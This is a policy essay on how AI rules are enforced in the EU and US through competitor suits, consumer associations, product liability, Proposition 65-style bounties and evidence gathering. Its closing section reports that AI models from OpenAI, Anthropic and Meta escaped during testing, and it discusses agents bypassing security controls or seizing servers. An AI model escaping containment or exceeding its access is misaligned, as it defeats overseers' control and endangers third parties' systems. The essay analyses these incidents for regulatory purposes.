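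In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which ones affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which several nonprofits and researchers ask the Commission to follow up with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Commission's publicly known steps against the two companies had not gone beyond questions and warnings.

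Staffing may be one reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the nonprofit Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two figures may not count the same jobs, but they suggest that the Office is far too small for its task.

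The Commission has also used other laws. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over sexualized images made with Grok, under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Since December 2 the AI Act itself has banned AI systems that generate such images without the consent of the person shown.

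### Complaining without being able to sue

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or company that suspects a breach can complain to the responsible authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. EU data protection law (the GDPR) gives people more rights, letting them take a regulator to court for ignoring a complaint and sue the company that misused their data.

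Someone harmed by a breach of the AI Act would have to base a claim on another law. German law, for instance, lets people claim damages from a company that negligently breaks a law meant to protect them. Whether particular AI Act duties count as such laws is unsettled.

The right to complain is also narrower for models than for products. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* accepts complaints from anyone, but only about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT. Complaints about model developers' duties, including safety evaluations and summaries of training data, go through a separate channel. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, only companies that build on the model can use this channel, and they must show that they qualify and give reasons for the complaint. Employees and others who work with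 a developer can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool.

A watchdog group like the Midas Project could therefore write to the AI Office about a missing safety evaluation, but would have no formal right to complain. A start-up that sells a coding assistant built on OpenAI's model would have that right, even if it competes with OpenAI's own coding assistant.

### How German companies police their rivals

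German unfair competition law treats some breaches of other laws as unfair. The broken rule must be meant to regulate market conduct in the interest of consumers, competitors or other participants, and the breach must be capable of noticeably harming them. Any competitor can then ask a court to stop the practice (Fratini, 2024).

The competitor usually begins with a lawyer's letter demanding that the company stop and promise to pay a penalty if it breaks the rule again. If the complaint is justified, the company normally has to pay the competitor's legal costs. If the company refuses to sign the promise, a court can issue a temporary order within weeks and fine it up to €250,000 each time it disobeys. The competitor can therefore get a result while the disputed product is still on sale.

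Some lawyers sent these letters in bulk to collect the fees, so in 2020 legislators limited who has to pay. A competitor can no longer recover the cost of a warning letter about missing information or labels online, which would probably include a missing notice that a chatbot is not human. The competitor can still sue over the missing notice, and the loser of a German lawsuit generally pays both sides' legal costs.

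A Bundestag paper describes a years-long disagreement among German lawyers about whether competitors could use this law against breaches of the GDPR. Opponents of such lawsuits pointed out that the GDPR expressly allows member states to let associations sue without a mandate from the people affected, but has no such clause for competitors. Supporters answered that the GDPR's list of remedies was not meant to be complete.

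A dispute between two pharmacists settled whether a business can sue a competitor over its handling of customers' data. The owner of the Lindenapotheke pharmacy had been selling medicines on Amazon since 2017. A competitor argued that customers' orders revealed information about their health, so the seller needed their explicit consent to process the data. The lower courts agreed, and Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the EU's top court whether a competitor could bring such a case.

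In October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR does not stop a member state from letting competitors sue over breaches, alongside regulators and the people whose data is at stake (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024). The judges thought such suits could prevent many breaches and so strengthen those people's rights. They also held that an order for medicine is health data, even if no prescription is needed and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

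On March 27, 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof (2025) applied that judgment and held that processing the orders without explicit consent broke a rule of market conduct. The same day, it ruled for a federation of consumer organizations that had sued Facebook because its app center did not properly tell users what data games would collect. The court reasoned that personal data serves as a "currency" online, so people need this information to make an informed choice, according to the law firm Heuking (2025). The federation did not need a mandate from any affected user, according to Bird & Bird's *German Court Rules That Data Protection Breaches Can Be Prosecuted*.

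Both cases took a long time. The Facebook case concerned an app center from 2012, and the final ruling in the pharmacists' case came about eight years after the first Amazon sales. Later cases should be faster because the legal question is settled. TCI Rechtsanwälte advises companies in *Competitors may issue warnings for violations of the GDPR* that their risk has increased.

### Which AI Act duties could a rival enforce?

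The Bundesgerichtshof has not yet ruled on whether competitors can sue over the AI Act. A defendant would argue that the Act lists who can enforce it and leaves out competitors. That argument failed in the Lindenapotheke case, and Article 85 of the Act expressly preserves other legal remedies. The competitor could also cite *Muñoz v Frumar* (2002), in which the EU court held that a fruit trader must be able to sue a rival for breaking EU quality standards for grapes, even though public inspectors also enforced those standards.

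The competitor would then have to show that the particular duty regulates conduct in the market. In 2015 the Bundesgerichtshof let a company sue over headphones that lacked a permanent manufacturer's label, because missing labels could leave other manufacturers with higher disposal costs. But in 2000 it had rejected a claim about a factory's emissions. The court held that breaking environmental law during production was not unfair competition, even if it saved the company money, because the breach happened before the company did anything in the market.

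| AI Act duty | Applies from | Could a German rival sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that a chatbot is not human; label deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Probably, because the duty informs consumers |
| Do not manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways | February 2, 2025 | Probably, because the ban protects consumers |
| Meet safety requirements for high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Probably, because German courts usually accept suits over product safety rules |
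| Publish a summary of a model's training data | August 2, 2025 | Uncertain, because the summary mainly helps copyright holders |
| Assess a model's large-scale risks and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 | Doubtful, because the duty mainly protects the general public |

A developer's risk assessment is hard to classify. It happens inside the company before release, like factory production, but it is meant to make the released model safer, like a product safety test. A rival would have a stronger case about risks to the model's customers than about a risk to everyone, such as help with building a biological weapon.

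Competitors face a further obstacle in enforcing the last two duties in the table, because the Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI could argue that a German judge therefore cannot enforce those rules. A competitor would answer that the clause divides work between public authorities and does not cover civil lawsuits. Both readings are plausible, but OpenAI's seems stronger because legislators wanted a single enforcer, and a German court would undermine that if it interpreted the safety duties differently from the Commission. If OpenAI's reading is right, competitors will mostly be able to enforce rules on what customers see, and only the AI Office will enforce the rules on the most dangerous models.

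### The Spanish judgment against Meta

A German injunction stops a practice, but competitors have also won a large sum in a Spanish court. On November 19, 2025, a commercial court in Madrid ruled for the media association AMI and other Spanish media companies, including the publishers of *El País* and *El Mundo*, that compete with Meta for advertising.

Under Spanish law, they had to prove both that Meta had broken the GDPR and that the breach gave it a significant competitive advantage, according to Wolters Kluwer's *AMI vs META*. The court found that from May 2018 to August 2023 Meta had no valid legal basis for using people's data to personalize advertisements. It reasoned that if Meta had obeyed the law, it would have had less data on fewer users, so its advertisements would have been less effective. Competitors that obeyed the GDPR could not match Meta's advertisements.

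Fortune (2024) reported that Meta had denied using personal data in that way or gaining any advantage. But Meta did not give the court its Spanish accounts, so the judge accepted the plaintiffs' estimate that it had earned €5.28 billion in Spain during the period. He treated all of that revenue as the product of the breach and awarded AMI's members €479 million, or about 9 percent of it, based on their share of the Spanish advertising market. They also received €60 million in interest.

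That calculation can be disputed because, without the breach, Meta could still have sold advertisements to users who consented, or shown everyone advertisements that did not depend on personal data. It would have earned less, but surely something. Meta said it would appeal to the Madrid Provincial Court, according to Particle News' *Madrid court orders Meta to pay 479 million to 87 publishers*. Spanish radio and television stations have brought a similar suit for €160 million.

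The plaintiffs also depended on a public enforcer. Ireland's data protection regulator had already found that Meta had no valid basis for processing users' data, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove this from scratch. The regulator fined Meta €390 million for its conduct across Europe, less than the Madrid court awarded for Spain alone. The users whose data Meta had misused received nothing from the Spanish judgment.

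A rival could bring a similar suit against an AI developer if the AI Office found that the developer had broken the AI Act. The rival would still have to show that it lost sales because of the breach. That would be fairly easy if the developer had skipped months of mandatory testing to launch first, but hard if it had only filed an incident report late.

### Consumer associations

Under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved associations can sue on behalf of consumers over breaches of listed EU laws, which now include the AI Act. An association can ask for an injunction without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. It can also seek compensation or refunds for consumers who suffered a loss. These suits are the closest European equivalent to an American class action over AI rules, but they cover only consumers, so a business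 customer or a job applicant would probably not qualify.

In an early AI case, an association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta from training its AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The association relied on data protection and digital markets law, not the AI Act. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to issue an urgent order because it found, on a preliminary view, that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts. The association still got a ruling before the training was due to start, which an individual user could hardly have afforded to seek.

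The directive bars a defendant's competitors from funding suits for compensation, so Google, for example, could not fund one against OpenAI. Germany also bars outside investors who would receive more than 10 percent of the award. In the earlier billing example, where a million customers had each lost €40 and the case cost €2 million, an investor could earn at most €4 million. With a 30 percent chance of winning, it could expect €1.2 million and would not fund the case, whereas an American lawyer on a 25 percent fee would take it.

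In practice the award would be even smaller, because German consumers must sign up to take part. The Netherlands includes its residents automatically unless they opt out, which makes it more attractive for large claims. Publicly funded associations, such as Germany's consumer federation, can bring cases that would not interest an investor, but like attorneys general they have limited budgets.

### Product liability from December 9, 2026

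The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers people who suffer physical or psychological injury, damaged property or lost personal data because of a defective product. It replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. European plaintiffs therefore won't need to argue, as Americans have, over whether a chatbot is a product, but courts will still have to decide when a chatbot's answers make it defective.

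As under American strict liability, an injured person must prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

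The directive also gives individuals an indirect way to use the AI Act. A court must presume that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the person suffered. If high-risk medical software missed the Act's accuracy requirements and gave a patient the wrong dose, she could cite the breach in her own lawsuit. She could do this without a regulator acting first, but only after the high-risk requirements take effect.

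Products placed on the market before December 9 remain under the old rules. Developers often update chatbots, so courts may have to decide whether an update changed an older chatbot enough to make it a new product.

The directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have made some of those claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A European job applicant rejected by biased software will therefore have to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law, even after the AI Act's hiring rules take effect in December 2027.

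## Does enforcement by rivals or the state serve safety?

An enforcer who sues for money, votes or an advantage over a competitor can still make AI safer, but much depends on what the law rewards. California's Proposition 65 lets private parties enforce its rules on toxic chemicals. Lawyers have collected large fees under it, sometimes for settlements that protected nobody, but manufacturers have also removed harmful chemicals from their products. Private lawsuits are less suited to the most severe AI risks because they usually come after the harm, the company may be unable to pay for a disaster, and it holds most of the evidence.

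### Four questions to ask about a case

A lawsuit can succeed without making anyone safer. To judge whether it improved safety, one can ask whether the conduct was dangerous, whether the remedy changed that conduct, who received the money, and whether anyone would have sued without the prospect of commercial or political gain.

| Question | Individuals | Attorneys general | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
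| Was the conduct dangerous? | Yes in the chatbot death cases; rarely in suits over fingerprints or calls | Yes in California's suit over the Hugging Face attack; less clearly in the largest privacy settlements | Rarely: 2 of the 126 cases that Petty examined concerned safety |
| Did the remedy change it? | Sometimes: Clearview accepted limits on its sales, but unwanted calls did not fall | Sometimes: Pieces agreed to explain its accuracy figures, but Meta had ended face recognition before Texas sued | Usually only the advertising changed |
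| Who received the money? | Lawyers, and victims who filed claims | The state and, in Texas, private law firms | The competitor, if anyone |
| Would anyone have sued without a gain? | Some bereaved families, but few class action lawyers | Often unclear, because a good case can also win votes | Almost never |

How much an enforcement action serves safety depends mostly on how dangerous the conduct was and how much it changed. Texas's settlement with Pieces probably did more for safety than its settlement with Meta, although Texas collected nothing from Pieces and $1.4 billion from Meta. The money still matters indirectly, because it influences which cases lawyers look for next.

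A lawsuit brought for selfish reasons can still have value, but those reasons help predict which dangers nobody will sue over, such as a risky practice that competitors share or a missing safety test that would win an attorney general no votes.

### Why an enforcer's interests differ from the public's

Economist Steven Shavell explained in 1982 why people may bring too many lawsuits or too few. A plaintiff considers what she will win and spend, but has no reason to consider what the suit costs the defendant and the court, or how much harm to others the threat of such suits prevents.

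Suppose an AI product has a 10 percent chance of costing each customer $10,000, and the developer has no way to reduce that chance. Suing costs a customer $3,000, and defending the suit costs the developer $2,000. Every injured customer sues, because recovering $10,000 is worth spending $3,000. The suits compensate the victims but prevent no losses, and each one costs the two sides $5,000 in total. Insurance could probably compensate the same people for less.

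Now suppose the loss is only $1,000, and the developer could cut the chance of it from 10 percent to 1 percent by spending $10 per customer. Nobody sues, because a suit still costs $3,000, so the developer doesn't spend the $10 and the expected loss stays at $100 per customer. If every injured customer would sue, the developer would spend the $10 to avoid most of the suits. The total cost per customer, including the remaining losses and both sides' legal bills, would fall to $70. Class actions and statutory damages can lead customers to bring these suits.

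William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that such rewards can also be too generous. Suppose each violation does $1,000 of harm. A state could catch every violator and fine each one $1,000, or catch one in ten and fine each one $10,000. Companies expect to pay the same either way, but catching one in ten takes fewer investigators. If private enforcers keep the fines, however, the $10,000 attracts more of them. If they catch half of all violators, the expected fine rises to $5,000, five times the harm, and companies spend too much on avoiding trivial breaches. Illinois's biometric law created this risk while it allowed damages for every scan.

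Landes and Posner also valued public officials' freedom to ignore harmless technical breaches, which private enforcers will pursue if doing so is profitable. But economist A. Mitchell Polinsky pointed out in 1980 that private enforcers can also do too little. They stop when fines no longer cover the cost of catching violators, whereas a state can enforce the law at a loss if the deterrence is worth it.

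A competitor has a further motive for enforcement. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs also rise. The competitors charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its prices or win some of their customers. Unlike in a price war, it does not have to sell at a loss or drive anyone out of business.

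Lawsuits and regulations can both burden smaller developers more than larger ones, relative to their revenue. If a new rule forces every developer to spend $50 million a year on monitoring, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.5 percent of it, while one with $600 million spends more than 8 percent.

### When a selfish enforcer still helps

Playskool sued to protect its brand, but its lawsuit still took an unsafe toy off the market. The public benefited because Playskool could protect its brand only by removing the danger. A lawyer who earns the same fee whether or not the product changes has no such reason to insist on a safer one.

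Enforcement serves safety only if the underlying rule forbids something harmful. A competitor that enforces a pointless labeling rule merely raises costs. Someone with no stake in the case should review any settlement, because the plaintiff and the defendant may both prefer a cheap deal that leaves the danger in place. A weak suit should also cost the plaintiff enough to discourage filing it just to get a settlement.

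American courts also consider the merits of a case before the motive when applying antitrust law. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court held that suing a competitor does not violate antitrust law unless the suit is objectively baseless, however hostile the plaintiff's intentions. An AI developer with a reasonable case may therefore sue purely to delay a rival's model. The delay benefits the public if the model is dangerous, but if the breach was harmless, it only makes customers wait longer for a useful product.

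### What Proposition 65 achieved

Nearly two-thirds of California's voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to significant amounts of any of the roughly 900 chemicals the state has linked to cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses may keep using the chemical if they give the warning. The penalty is up to $2,500 per day for each violation.

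The attorney general and some local prosecutors can sue, but so can anyone else, including people never exposed to the chemical. A private enforcer must give the company and the public prosecutors 60 days' notice and certify that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence. She can't sue if a prosecutor is already pursuing the violation. If she wins, she receives a quarter of the penalty, and the company may also have to pay her legal fees. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (Polsky and Schwarzman, 2020) reports that private suits number in the thousands and public ones only in the hundreds.

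A small group files most of the notices. According to National Law Review, about 40 private enforcers sent 5,398 of them in 2024, up from 4,142 the year before. The 2024 total averages about 135 per enforcer.

Proposition 65 settlements totaled $26.8 million in 2022, $50.2 million in 2023 and $101.5 million in 2024, according to CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025). CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, blames "bounty hunters" for these sums, but its figures come from the AG's yearly summaries, which also include the AG's own settlements. The number of settlements rose by about half between 2022 and 2024 while the total amount almost quadrupled, so larger payments explain most of the increase.

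Lawyers received most of the money from Proposition 65 settlements in 2018. According to the California Attorney General, 77.5 percent of the $35.2 million went to their fees and costs and 17.1 percent to penalties. In the consumer settlements under Illinois's biometric law, lawyers typically took 20 to 40 percent. The two shares are not fully comparable, because Proposition 65 suits do not seek compensation for victims, so the fees did not reduce anyone's damages. Fees and costs came to $27.3 million, while the quarter of the penalties that private plaintiffs keep came to $1.5 million. A lawyer therefore has much more reason to negotiate over the fee than over the penalty.

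Some settlements did little for the public. In 2024 the AG objected to a deal with the tuna company Bumble Bee because it allowed customers' exposure to mercury to increase without a warning, but a judge approved it. The California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) describes an earlier settlement over propane tanks, which a judge also approved although the AG objected that the warnings would never reach the people using the tanks.

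In 2026 legislators responded with a bill that the AG sponsored. A judge must now find that a private settlement is in the public interest before approving it, according to CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026). The law presumes that it is if the company reduces people's exposure or adds a missing warning. Previously, a judge who thought the lawyers' fees were too high had to reject the whole settlement, which delayed any improvement to the product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) explains that if the AG objects to the fees, the judge can now approve the rest of the settlement and decide the fees separately.

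There is good evidence that Proposition 65 also changed products. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports that 78 percent of the 32 business leaders interviewed said the law had led companies to change their products' ingredients. Among the manufacturers, 63 percent said it also affected products sold outside California. Companies made these changes mainly to avoid selling anything with a cancer warning on it. Interviews cannot measure how much less of a chemical people absorbed, and business leaders may want their companies to seem careful.

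A comparison of factory emissions avoids that problem. Between 1986 and 1996, emissions of chemicals on the Proposition 65 list fell considerably more in California than in the country as a whole, but Polsky and Schwarzman report that emissions of other chemicals did not. If California's general environmental rules had caused the difference, emissions of the other chemicals should have fallen faster there too. The comparison comes from the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group. David Roe, the main author of Proposition 65, published an account of it.

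Knox, Schwarzman and Rudel (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, found from national health survey data that levels of several chemicals in people's bodies fell after California listed them. The levels also fell nationwide, perhaps because manufacturers sell the same products everywhere, but other regulations could also have lowered them.

Manufacturers sometimes replaced one harmful chemical with another. In 2003, California listed DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastic. Its levels in Californians then fell, while levels of the similar but unlisted DiNP rose. DiNP levels declined only after the state listed it in 2013, according to EHN's *Stricter toxic chemical rules reduce Californians’ exposures*. AI developers could respond to a narrow rule the same way, for instance by replacing a banned design with one that makes teenagers just as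 dependent on a chatbot.

Private enforcement has also produced too many warnings, much as Landes and Posner would predict. Signs in parking garages and apartment buildings warn that chemicals are present without helping anyone avoid them. One private plaintiff sued to require a cancer warning for coffee, but in 2019 the state exempted coffee because it had found no significant cancer risk from drinking it.

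Legislators could adapt this system for AI. A watchdog group such as the Midas Project could notify the AG that a developer had broken its safety framework, wait 60 days, and sue if the AG did nothing. A quarter share of the maximum penalty under SB 53, California's frontier safety law, would be $250,000. Even without a share of the penalty, the group could bring some cases if losing developers had to pay the group's legal fees.

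Outsiders can have a laboratory measure the lead in a ceramic bowl and compare it with a threshold, but they cannot measure whether a developer followed its own testing procedures. Private enforcement would therefore work better for visible duties, such as reminding teenagers that a chatbot is not human. A general warning on every chatbot would achieve little. Companies avoid Proposition 65 labels partly for fear that customers will choose a product without one, and no developer would lose customers to a rival if all chatbots carried the same warning.

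### When a company cannot pay for the harm

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell examined what happens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm but save the developer only $100 million, so a developer that cares only about money will not pay for it.

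Character.AI's bankruptcy is a small example of the same problem. After a much larger disaster, even a rich developer might be unable to compensate its victims, and shareholders generally lose only what they invested. Raising damages from $500 billion to $1 trillion would not help if the company could not pay the first amount, and there would be no lawsuit if the disaster killed most people.

Shavell discussed requiring companies to carry liability insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. An insurer that could tell which developers were careless would charge them more, but no insurer could easily cover a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars. Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been disasters, while the developer can still pay. This works only if a serious danger first causes a smaller accident that someone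 can sue over.

The stronger solution is to require precautions before anyone is harmed and let a public body enforce them. An order to fix a model or stop releasing it can prevent a disaster even if the developer has few assets. Competitors and individuals can sometimes win such orders too, but they usually need to show an injury of their own, and every enforcer needs evidence of the danger.

### How enforcers can get the evidence

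An attorney general can subpoena a company's records before suing, but how much this helps depends on the company's answers, as California found with OpenAI. The power works best when the attorney general's staff already know what to ask for and will go to court if the company delays.

Incident reports can help enforcers decide where to look. SB 53 shortens its usual 15-day reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But Constantin reports that the law's disclosure rules did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI revealed voluntarily. A company also can't report an incident it doesn't notice.

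An auditor can look for problems that the developer has missed or prefers not to report. Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Auditors have less reason to be strict if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment, published in 2013, with factories in Gujarat, India. They assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. The factories they inspected then reduced their pollution.

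Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has kept out of its official records, such as an order to skip a test. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation but does not pay them. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases with penalties of more than $1 million. Even 30 percent of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, which might not make up for losing a well-paid career at an AI developer.

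Employee tips, company records, audits and incident reports work best together. An attorney general can use an employee's tip to decide which records to demand, and an auditor can check whether the company's incident reports are complete. Competitors have little access to this information before they sue, which is another reason they are poorly suited to enforcing rules on dangers inside a developer's laboratory.

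### Why did OpenAI ask for a stricter law?

On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. It defined these incidents narrowly, as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law.

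OpenAI said it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry. It had reason to, because its own models had just escaped during testing, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes. OpenAI had also paused some work on its Astra model until it could add stronger security controls.

A stricter law could also protect OpenAI's lead. The company said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, a technology executive quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), said competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. Salop and Scheffman described this strategy of raising rivals' costs. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If the new rules had the same threshold, they would exempt start-ups and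 burden developers just above it the most. Google could afford to comply more easily than OpenAI.

OpenAI may also have wanted to reassure regulators and investors after the attack. It made the request ten days before the legislature's two-year session ended, which left little time to pass a bill that year but let the company take a public position immediately. In the same post, OpenAI supported compatible state laws that could become the basis for a national standard, which would spare it from following different rules in each state.

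These motives can coexist. If OpenAI has to pay for monitoring anyway, it benefits when its rivals do too, because they can no longer gain time by skipping it. The public also benefits if the monitoring catches escaping agents before they do damage.

The proposal's details matter more than its motive. An agent that took control of OpenAI's own servers might fall outside the definition of an incident, although the proposed cybersecurity rules could cover it. The two changes OpenAI listed also did not include a higher penalty or a right for anyone besides the attorney general to sue. If monitoring cost $50 million a year, as in the earlier example, a developer might find it cheaper to skip it and risk a $1 million penalty.
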